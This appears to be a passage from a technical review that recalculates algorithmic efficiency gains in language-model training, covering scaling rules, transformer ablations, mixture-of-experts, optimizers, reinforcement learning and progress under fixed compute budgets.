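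A second problem is the compute figure used in the 2020 rule. Kaplan and colleagues stated the rule in terms of the least compute that could reach a given loss, using very small batches. A run at the batch size they recommended takes twice as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the whole budget into the rule, which gives 7.7 billion parameters at 10^21 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues put Kaplan's recommendation at 4.68 billion, which is what the rule gives for half the budget. The next table shows the gain recalculated with each change.

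| Budget (FLOP) | Gundlach and colleagues | Refitted loss formula | Half the budget in the 2020 rule | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.9 |

The pattern holds, but the gain at large budgets is much less certain than the gain at middle budgets. The row for 10^16 FLOP is also doubtful, because the 2020 rule does not count the vocabulary table. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1.7 million parameters outside the table has about 7 million in total, which is much closer to the best size. Counting the table's compute too raises the budget to 4 × 10^16 FLOP and lowers the first column's gain to about 1.3.

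#### A second estimate for large models

Ho and colleagues calculated the same gain as 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2 and 4-fold at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The formula from Gundlach and colleagues gives a similar 1.8-fold gain at 10^21 FLOP, roughly GPT-2's scale, but a 26-fold gain at PaLM's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The estimates probably differ because the two groups used different parts of the 2020 work. Gundlach and colleagues used the published rule, in which model size grows as about C^0.73. Ho and colleagues used Kaplan's formula for loss as a function of parameters and tokens, which describes models trained until they stop improving, and found the split between the two that minimized loss. With that split, model size grows as about C^0.56. This is already close to the 2022 rule, so switching to that rule gains less. When the method of Gundlach and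 colleagues uses the same split, it gives a gain of about 1.5 times at 10^21 FLOP and 3 times at PaLM's budget, near the figures that Ho and colleagues report.

### What developers actually did

Either calculation describes history only if developers followed the rule. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models the recipe is unclear. Ho and colleagues think developers stayed close to the rule, because GPT-3 had 1.7 training tokens per parameter and PaLM had 1.44. But at GPT-3's training budget, the rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it gives a model with about 510 billion parameters and 0.2 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

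Hoffmann and colleagues list the sizes and training data of several models from the period, which allows a direct test. The table puts these figures, and the equivalent ones for PaLM, into the loss formula that Gundlach and colleagues use. The last column shows the gain if each developer had followed the 2020 rule exactly.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Gain available to the actual model | Gain assumed under the 2020 rule |
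|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 3.4 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0 | 11 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 3.9 | 13 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 6.3 | 17 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 3.6 | 26 |

The real models wasted far less compute than they would have under Kaplan's rule. With the refitted formula, all five gains fall to between 1.6 and 3. The gains do not clearly grow with budget, but a trend could easily be missed with only five models whose budgets span little more than one order of magnitude. Many developers seem to have settled on about 300 billion tokens and put extra compute into parameters. That was a mistake in the same direction as Kaplan's rule, but a smaller one.

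The 2020 rule is an even less certain starting point for small developers. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers typically trained models until they were close to their best possible loss. They calculated that their own method needed 65% less compute than training to 2% above that loss, a 2.9-fold gain at any budget. A university group that had been training small models almost to completion may therefore have saved more compute by adopting the 2020 rule than by later replacing it.

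### Training beyond the optimum

Many developers now also depart from the 2022 rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that they train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. The rule minimizes loss for a given training budget and does not count the compute needed to use the model afterwards, about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it processes.

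A developer could train a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. According to the refitted formula, a model of about 400 million parameters could reach the same loss with ten times as many tokens per parameter, but training it would take about 1.6 times the compute. The smaller model would use 60% less compute to process each token, which would offset the extra training compute after about 58 billion tokens. At a hundred times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, reaching the same loss takes 5.4 times the compute, which would be worthwhile only for a very heavily used model.

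Overtraining therefore loses some or all of the gain from the 2022 correction, at least if only training compute is counted. At 10^22 FLOP, a model trained at ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters would keep a gain of only about 1.4, compared with 2.2 in the refitted column. At 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, it would be less efficient to train than a model that followed the 2020 rule. Below the crossing point, the 2020 rule also gives more tokens per parameter than is optimal, as developers now prefer, with 67 at 10^18 FLOP.

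### The value of the correction at 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP

In every version of the calculation, the switch cuts the compute a developer in this range needs by a factor of between 1.0 and 1.4. At 10^20 FLOP, a training run costs about $260 at present prices, and the highest estimate, a factor of 1.2, would save about $45. By comparison, the curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply that replacing an LSTM with a transformer cuts compute by a factor of 26 to 93 over the same range of LSTM budgets. At 10^20 FLOP, the switch may be more useful for reducing running costs, since the best model in the first calculation has less than half the parameters of the one the 2020 rule recommends.

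## Smaller innovations, mixture-of-experts and optimizers

Developers have made many smaller changes to language models since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues tested some of these changes together and found that they save about the same proportion of compute in small runs as in larger ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which they did not train, probably save more as budgets grow. The savings from new optimizers seem to stay level or shrink, although researchers still disagree about this.

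### Changes to the transformer's components

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an alternative. They trained each version on 20 tokens per parameter, which by the 6ND rule takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, and tried at least three learning rates. They measured each gain at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

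| Change | What the newer component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GELU to SwiGLU | Lets one transformed copy of a layer's input control how much of another copy passes through | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary position encoding | Rotates each token's internal numbers by an angle that depends on its position, which tells attention how far apart tokens are | 1.44 |
| Normalization after each layer to normalization before it | Rescales the numbers to a standard size before a layer processes them | 1.87 |
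| SGD to AdamW | Sets the size of each training step separately for every parameter | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Lowers the learning rate along a different curve during training | Under 1.05 |

A model with a loss of 5.3 gives the right token a typical probability of about 0.5%, so these gains apply to very weak models. The figure for rotary encoding is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite other estimates of 10–30% and 70%, and expect the gain to depend on passage length.

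The 2017-style transformer reverses four of the changes together, all except the optimizer. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. Taken at face value, that difference means the four changes' combined gain grows by about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, or 1.8-fold between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows nearly 50-fold over the same range. In a separate experiment, models trained with SGD and AdamW also had almost the same scaling exponent.

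Gundlach and colleagues conclude that none of these changes alone has much effect on the exponent. That is likely but doesn't strictly follow, because a component that helps more at scale could offset one that helps less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives some independent support. The changes it classed as independent of compute had a combined gain of up to 3.5 in tests on small language models of two sizes.

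### Why the gains do not multiply

If the four changes worked independently, their separate gains would multiply to 3.55, but the fitted curves for the old and new transformers differ by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform even worse than it did in a Model T.

Such a mismatch inflates the product when, for example, two components work only in combination and together halve the compute a model needs. Removing either one loses the entire saving, so each ablation shows a twofold gain. Multiplying the two results gives a fourfold gain, twice the true figure. Components can also suit one architecture better than another. Adam helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used plain SGD or another optimizer, RMSProp.

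Part of the shortfall comes from how Gundlach and colleagues measured it. They took the separate gains from the training curves of individual models, but the combined gain of 1.33 from lines fitted to many models. When they also compared individual training curves for the old and new transformers, the combined gain was 2.7, so multiplying the separate gains overstates it by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.7. They use the lower combined gain in their estimate of a 3,360-fold total gain by 2023. Using the higher one would roughly double that total.

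### Mixture-of-experts

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token passes through every layer in full. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately, with a set of networks called experts. A small router network sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have many more parameters without using more compute per token. For these models, N in the 6ND rule counts only the active parameters, those that process a given token.

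Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts halves the compute needed at every scale. Because routing is difficult to get right in very small models, they based the figure on published comparisons, most of which found a twofold gain or less. Forethought argues that the assumption is wrong, citing two studies that found much larger gains, which grow with compute.

#### A sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP

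Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They compared designs at budgets of about 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and fitted a formula for the gain over a dense model:

gain = (A + 0.016)^(1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀C + 0.0167 (log₂G)² − 0.117 log₂G)

A is the proportion of experts that process each token, C is training compute, and G is the granularity, which is higher when the experts are smaller and more numerous. The paper does not state the bases of the logarithms, but the ones used here reproduce its results. With 3.1% of experts active and a granularity of 12, the exponent at 10^22 FLOP is −0.649 and the gain is 7.2. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26.

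Tian and colleagues tested the prediction by training two models on a trillion tokens each. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. By the 6ND rule, the mixture-of-experts model took 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train and the dense model took 3.7 × 10^22. Their final losses differed by about 0.01. The mixture-of-experts model had the higher average test score, 45.5 against 44.0, but scored much lower on one collection of hard reasoning tasks, 35.7 against 48.0.

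This is good evidence for a large gain, though perhaps not a sevenfold one. The dense model trained on about eight times as much text as the 20-token rule recommends, so a larger dense model trained on less text might have reached the same loss with less compute.

#### A twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, fitted separate scaling laws to the two kinds of model:

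- Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3 / N^0.126 + 26.7 / D^0.127
- Mixture-of-experts: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1 / G^0.58) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

Here N includes every expert, active or not. Krajewski and colleagues predict that their best mixture-of-experts model at 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP would have a loss of 2.49. Under the dense law, a dense model would need 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP to reach the same loss, or 19 times as much. The table repeats this calculation for two other budgets and compares the results with those from Tian and colleagues' formula.

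| Mixture-of-experts budget (FLOP) | Gain, Tian and colleagues | Gain, Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 × 10^20 | 5 | 19 |
| 6 × 10^21 | 7 | 21 |

Both gains grow with compute, but small budgets get a much larger share of the second. The gain in the first column more than doubles over the range, while in the second column a run of 3 × 10^18 FLOP already gets three-quarters of the gain of a run about two thousand times as large.

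Tian and colleagues suggest that the results disagree because Krajewski and colleagues used one set of training settings throughout, activated a smaller proportion of the experts, and defined granularity differently. The last two differences explain little, because putting Krajewski's design into Tian's formula raises the gain at 10^20 FLOP only from 4.6 to 5.5. The training settings, the data or the fitted curves probably account for most of the gap. If Krajewski's settings suited the mixture-of-experts models better than the dense ones, they would have inflated the gain.

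Krajewski and colleagues also predict a more than 40-fold gain above 10^25 FLOP, but this prediction is much less reliable. Their mixture-of-experts runs used no more than about 7 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6ND rule. At 5 × 10^25 FLOP, their law predicts a loss of 1.37, which is below most estimates of the irreducible loss for web text, although those estimates come from other datasets and tokenizers.

#### Earlier evidence of a shrinking gain

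Some earlier studies found the opposite trend. In 2022, Clark and colleagues concluded that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models at very large sizes. Krajewski and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both attribute this to Clark and colleagues training models of every size on the same amount of text. Mixture-of-experts models need more text before they outperform dense models, so the larger ones did not train for long enough. The dense model in Tian's trillion-token test also learned faster at first.

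Theory does not settle the question either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law, but not the exponents. On balance, the experiments that adjusted the amount of text to the budget suggest that the gain grows with scale, and Tian's more careful tuning makes the lower figures more credible. Extending Tian's formula down to 10^16 FLOP gives a gain of 1.8, so the constant of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues use may be about right for their small runs. At their 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the formula gives 7.4, which would raise their total from 3,360 to about 12,500. But designs with many small experts mostly came into use after 2023.

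For a small developer, memory may be a bigger obstacle than compute. Tian's model uses about a seventh as much compute per token as its dense counterpart, but the developer has to store almost three times as many parameters.

### Optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns the corrections calculated at each training step into changes to the parameters. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjusts the whole update so that it has about the same strength in every direction. Shampoo and SOAP also work with whole matrices.

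Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Their models had 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text, or roughly 2 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Several earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that choosing a better learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW twice as fast, so many of those claims probably reflected a poorly tuned baseline.

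The best optimizers had a gain of up to 1.4 over well-tuned AdamW in the smallest models, but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But at a given model size, the gain from Muon and similar optimizers increased with the amount of training text. Developers with a larger budget usually train a larger model on more text, so these two trends partly offset each other.

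*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that Muon did worse relative to other optimizers as models grew, in tests on models of up to 720 million parameters, but a variant called D-Muon did not. This fits the explanation by Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, that the gains shrink when the learning rate and weight decay (a gradual shrinking of the parameters) are not adjusted to the width of each model. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with these adjustments, but the gain quickly disappeared without them.

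The disagreement is about very small differences in loss. At the scaling exponent of 0.05 that Qiu and colleagues cite, efficiency gains of 1.1x and 1.4x differ by about 1.2% in loss, and slightly worse settings could easily hide or create a difference of that size.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports nearly identical exponents for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, though AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank with scale, while the advantage of a new optimizer, ADANA, grew until AdamW needed about 40% more compute than ADANA.

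*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a better optimizer steepens the scaling curve, so its gain should grow with scale. To reconcile this with the results of Wen and colleagues, the paper suggests that larger networks may learn features that provide some of the benefit a better optimizer would otherwise provide. It also estimates that differences in tuning AdamW can change a measured gain by 0.2 to 0.3, which is nearly the whole difference between 1.1 and 1.4.

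Tuning can hide a gain that grows with scale as well as one that stays constant. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a modification to Muon's weight decay. Careful tuning of ordinary Muon removed about 90% of the modification's apparent benefit in small models. The share that remained rose from 10% to 21% as the number of active parameters grew eightfold.

Large developers' choices are evidence against the prediction that Muon falls behind at 7 billion parameters. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that the developers of three leading Chinese models, Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, trained them with Muon. This isn't a controlled comparison at that scale, but it would be surprising if all three had chosen an optimizer that made their largest runs less efficient.

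Small developers may not see the full benefit even if the gain is larger for small models. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models when the two were compared by training time. In the standard version of Muon, the optimizer's own calculations took more than half of that time. Muon also lost more from poor tuning. With one randomly chosen group of settings, its score was on average 13.7% short of the best result, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found a similar problem in image-generating models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, where Muon made more progress per step but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner. Better implementations can reduce this overhead, and Wen and colleagues cite versions that add less than 10% to each step's computation.

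### Preventing failed runs

A compute-equivalent gain compares only runs that reached the target, so it doesn't measure the value of preventing failures. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm, a simplified form of normalization, and better learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training noticeably more stable. Similarly, SGD's scaling curve was about as steep as AdamW's, even though they found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD when each batch contained more than 128 passages.

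Stability matters more to developers with large budgets because they cannot afford many attempts. At the prices given earlier, trying 20 combinations of settings costs about $520 if each run uses 10^19 FLOP and $52 million if each uses 10^24. A large developer therefore has to predict good settings from smaller models. Wen and colleagues fitted formulas for doing this to models of up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings for AdamW gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found by direct search. A small developer can afford to search directly, so the method saves it much less.

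### Reinforcement learning

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Performance is usually measured as the proportion of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100%, so an ordinary power law fits it poorly.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve instead:

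R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the proportion solved after training with compute C, and R₀ is the proportion solved at the start. A is the ceiling that performance approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible improvement, and B sets how steeply performance rises. The experiments took more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters.

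Some methods changed the steepness of the curve, and others changed its ceiling. Updating the model continuously while it generated new answers, instead of in separate rounds, made the curve steeper but left the ceiling almost unchanged. Doing the final calculations at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined between those two levels. But precision mattered much less once Khatri and colleagues combined it with their other improvements, so a method's effect depends on the rest of the training recipe, as it does in pretraining.

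In one comparison, the steepness parameter B was 2.01 with the preferred training objective and 1.77 with an older one. If two such curves had the same ceiling and midpoint, there would be no efficiency gain at the midpoint and a 1.4-fold gain at ten times that compute. Below the midpoint, the older method would be better. Similar reversals occurred in the experiments. Small batches did better early on, but larger batches overtook them, and letting the model write longer answers slowed learning at first but later led to better results.

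Larger models also gain more from reinforcement learning. A large mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, not counting the extra pretraining. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also found that larger models learn more from the same compute and data, although the advantage levels off as models grow. Forethought suggests there may be a minimum useful scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. It considers the overall evidence for scale dependence suggestive but not conclusive.

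Developers with little compute may not be able to tell which methods have higher ceilings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that performance usually levels off far beyond the compute available to them. Over the range it tested, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve. Both gave reliable predictions for mathematics up to about twice the compute used in the fit, but less consistent ones for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues generally left the first 1,500 chip-hours out of their fits because early results were unstable. Even at the H800 rental prices used earlier, those hours would cost about $3,000, so their curves are little help in judging methods for developers who can spend less than that.

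## How much progress remains when compute is held fixed

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer, compute-optimal training and the smaller innovations together improved efficiency about 3,360-fold for a typical notable model of 2023, compared with the headline estimate of 22,000-fold. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations give only about a 20-fold improvement.

### The total at 2023 budgets

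The larger total is for a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and has three factors.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 rule to compute-optimal training | 3.7 | 16% |
| Smaller innovations and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All three multiplied | about 3,360 | 100% |

The last factor combines the measured 1.33-fold gain from newer transformer components with an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts.

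Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total to the two scale-dependent changes. They calculate this share from logarithms because the gains multiply. The base-10 logarithms of the three factors are 2.55, 0.57 and 0.41, and the first two make up 88% of their sum, 3.53. Removing the third factor, 2.6, would still reduce the total by much more than 12%, from 3,360 to about 1,300.

The first two factors are less independent than they look. Gundlach and colleagues trained their transformers with plenty of data, so their experiments compare LSTMs with transformers that have a good split between model size and data. That comparison gives a gain of about 1,300-fold at this budget. To find what a transformer following the 2020 rule would have gained, they divide by 3.7, the calculated factor by which the rule raises the compute needed. If the correction really reduced compute by a factor of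 2.2, as the refitted loss formula suggests, the transformer's factor rises to about 590. The total stays the same, so doubts about the 2020 rule affect only how it is divided between the two changes.

Multiplying the factors is also an approximation. A modern mixture-of-experts model matches a 2017-style transformer that uses 2.6 times as much compute, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is greater at that larger budget. Accounting for this would raise the estimate from 3,360 to about 4,600. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the LSTM's exponent, which alone could put the estimate anywhere from 485 to 35,860.

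### The same innovations at smaller budgets

Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, a 3,360-fold gain averages 2.1-fold a year and a 20-fold gain averages 1.3-fold a year. The headline 22,000-fold gain would average 2.5-fold a year over the same period, but it covers nine years, so it averages threefold a year.

The 3,360-fold gain requires a large budget, but the budget does not have to grow. These curves imply that a laboratory with a constant 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for each training run from 2012 onward would have had the full 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, 10^16 FLOP was typical of notable models in about 2013, although AlexNet had already used much more. If budgets had stayed at 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions would have saved far less compute.

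The two published totals seem to define the budget differently. The next table recalculates both from the fitted curves for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer, again multiplying by 1.33 for newer components and 2 for mixture-of-experts. The left-hand column gives the gain for a developer who trains a modern model with the stated budget. The right-hand column gives the compute saving when a modern model matches an LSTM trained with that budget.

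| Budget (FLOP) | Gain when the modern model has this budget | Per year | Gain when the LSTM has this budget | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 37 | 1.39 | 19 | 1.31 |
| 10^18 | 170 | 1.59 | 60 | 1.45 |
| 10^20 | 750 | 1.83 | 190 | 1.61 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,700 | 2.11 | 620 | 1.79 |

The published 20-fold gain fits the right-hand gains and the 3,360-fold gain fits the left-hand ones, allowing for rounded coefficients. Because the two figures use different definitions, comparing them makes the effect of scale look like a factor of about 170. With one definition throughout, the factor is about 100 on the left and 33 on the right. The effect is still very large, but a developer with a fixed 10^16 FLOP gains closer to 1.4-fold a year than 1.3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare progress in small runs with Moore's law, which would improve hardware 32-fold in ten years, or 1.4-fold a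 year. On these figures, better algorithms and better chips have helped the smallest runs about equally.

The progress behind these averages was uneven. Most of the gain at 10^16 FLOP came from the switch to the transformer. The changes after 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues count as scale-independent together give a 2.6-fold gain, or about 1.17-fold a year over six years, and most of that is the gain they assume for mixture-of-experts.

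A developer with fixed compute gains more than this 2.6-fold, because it also benefits from scale-dependent innovations, to an extent that depends on its budget. By the table, even a developer with a budget of 10^16 FLOP gained 31% to 39% a year, and one with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gained about 80% to 110%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with no growth in compute or human researchers. The rate at which efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the model's result. One of Tadepalli's four estimates of that rate spreads the 2.6-fold gain over eleven years, which gives 9% a year and leaves out the scale-dependent gains. Tadepalli notes that the 9% is much lower than the other three estimates, and the combined estimate is no higher than the lowest of those three.

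### Figures from the first version

Much of the discussion of this research uses numbers that Gundlach and colleagues have since revised. The first version of their paper, from November 2025, accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain at the same 2023 budget, or 2.2-fold a year. The November 2026 revision halved that total, entirely because the transformer's factor fell from 725 to 352. The revised experiments include LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million in the first version. Modest changes to small experiments can evidently have a large effect on the result at 10^22 FLOP.

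Forethought's August 2026 analysis contrasts a 21,400-fold efficiency gain by 2025 with growing budgets, calculated for a budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, with a 155-fold gain at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. Both numbers come from the first version of the curves. The revised curves would give roughly 8,000-fold at the larger budget and around 150-fold to 170-fold at the smaller one. The revision therefore barely changes the small-budget estimate, but it cuts the ratio between the two gains from about 140 to about 50.

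Forethought spreads its two totals over the eight years from 2017, which gives doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. If the LSTM instead represents the methods of 2012, as it does in the calculation for 2023, the doubling times are 11 and 21 months. Forethought also notes that the transformer accounts for almost all the progress at fixed compute, so the doubling time without it would be far longer.

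Two months before the revision, Cunningham and colleagues listed the findings as gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. Over eleven years, those rates compound to about 90-fold and 24,000-fold. The first total is close to the 100-fold upper limit that Gundlach and colleagues set for small runs with better data included, and the second is close to the headline estimate. Both annual rates are higher than those in the revised calculation.

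### Progress relative to what?

When gains depend on scale, the choice of reference algorithm affects both how fast progress appears to be and how large the total gain is.

Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, keeping the design the same but using about four times as much compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Its gain over a dense transformer stays twofold every year, under their assumption about mixture-of-experts. The company's models and their performance are the same in both comparisons, and the 63% growth arises because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases.

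The growth rate changes over time when progress is measured against other references. Against a transformer that follows the 2020 rule, the gain from compute-optimal training rises only from about 1.1 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but reaches about 3.4 by 10^22 FLOP. An observer would see several years of stagnation and then rapid progress, even though the company had not changed its method.

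A forecast of efficiency gains can mislead even if researchers don't run out of ideas. A forecaster could correctly predict that efficiency relative to LSTMs will grow by 63% a year until 2030, yet a company's models in 2030 might be no better than today's design trained with more compute. Multiplying the 63% by the growth in compute and applying the result to a modern model would count the benefit of larger budgets twice.

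The choice of reference model matters less for a developer with a fixed budget. Until the design changes, the efficiency gain stays constant against any reference, so its growth is zero whether it is measured against an LSTM or a dense transformer. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss also doesn't depend on the reference, although it does depend on which loss the researcher chooses.

### What the total leaves out

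A 3,360-fold gain is 6.5 times smaller than the headline 22,000-fold gain. Better data and tokenizers could account for most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of training datasets in which most common web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The comparison's creators, however, claimed a tenfold gain for their best dataset. Gundlach and colleagues also cite evidence that a poor tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%. Gains of 3 and 1.7 would multiply to about 5, leaving a factor of 1.3 unexplained.

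Closing the gap would not show that the decomposition is right. The 22,000-fold figure has a very wide range, and if Whitfill's argument about selection bias is correct, the true total could be much smaller. The scale-dependent innovations would then account for too much progress. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, sees no clean way to compare the two kinds of estimate because they measure somewhat different things. Ho thinks the experiments offer a plausible reason why measured progress has been so fast, which is a more modest claim than saying they fully account for it.

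Omitting data improvements matters more for the small-run total. If better datasets also triple efficiency at 10^16 FLOP, the 20-fold gain becomes 60-fold and the yearly gain rises from 1.3-fold to about 1.45-fold. Adding better tokenizers brings the total close to 100-fold and the yearly gain to 1.5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, partly because losses on different texts aren't comparable. They also note that the choice of data can change the scaling exponent, so a constant factor of 3 is only a rough estimate.

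The total also excludes post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times more pretraining compute. These models came after 2023, so excluding them makes the total a poor guide to progress since 2023. It does not distort the comparison with the 22,000-fold figure, which covers pretraining over roughly the same years as the total.

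Ho raises a related objection. In the year before February 2026, models became more capable without much growth in training compute. An old innovation whose benefit increases with budgets cannot explain that. Ho considers better data the likelier cause, though better data might itself make scaling curves steeper. The objection hardly weakens the account of 2012 to 2023, when budgets grew several million-fold on the trend Gundlach and colleagues use, but it is much stronger against using that account to predict what would happen if budgets stopped growing now.

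Forethought objects to the constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues reply in their revised appendix that newer recipes may well depend on scale but fall outside the period they study. The formula of Tian and colleagues implies a 12,500-fold total, which would leave less than a factor of 2 unexplained but hardly change the gain at 10^16 FLOP. This correction would widen the difference between small and large runs. Correcting for better data would instead raise the rate for small runs and might leave the difference as it is.

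### Would researchers adapt to a compute limit?

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithms have helped large training runs most, but they question whether this would continue under a lasting limit on compute.

They start with the usual model, in which capability is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

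capability = A × T

Here a better algorithm helps equally at every budget. They contrast it with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this second model, better algorithms help only up to a level set by compute. With 100 units of compute, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until compute also grows. If compute then doubles to 200 units, capability rises to 40,000. If compute stayed at 100 units permanently, capability would never exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms became.

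The fitted curves for language models lie between these cases. A transformer's effective compute, meaning the compute an LSTM would need to reach the same loss, grows as roughly the 1.3 to 1.4 power of the transformer's actual compute. That power would be 1 in the first model and 2 in the second once algorithmic progress has outpaced compute growth.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the bias towards large runs may result from researchers' choices. Developers expected their budgets to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for methods that would work well at larger scale. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than anyone could afford, and could not have tested them. If compute stopped growing for a long time, the most valuable discoveries would be ones that made better use of the available budget, and researchers might look for those instead.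 Economists call this directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic laboratories already work this way to some extent.

Ho is more sceptical. There could be many undiscovered innovations that greatly improve performance without more training compute, but Ho suspects they are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would probably have found them already. Cunningham and colleagues could reply that the best-funded researchers were not looking for them. Ho's own newsletter offers some support for this, citing Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. A company that is scaling up discards such methods, but a developer limited to small runs could still use them.

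The list of innovations in the decomposition may have the same bias. Gundlach and colleagues tested components that became standard in modern language models, and developers of large models did much to set that standard. A technique that helped only below 10^19 FLOP would have been unlikely to make the list. For example, the shorter warmup and better tuning that Porian and colleagues tested help mainly small runs.

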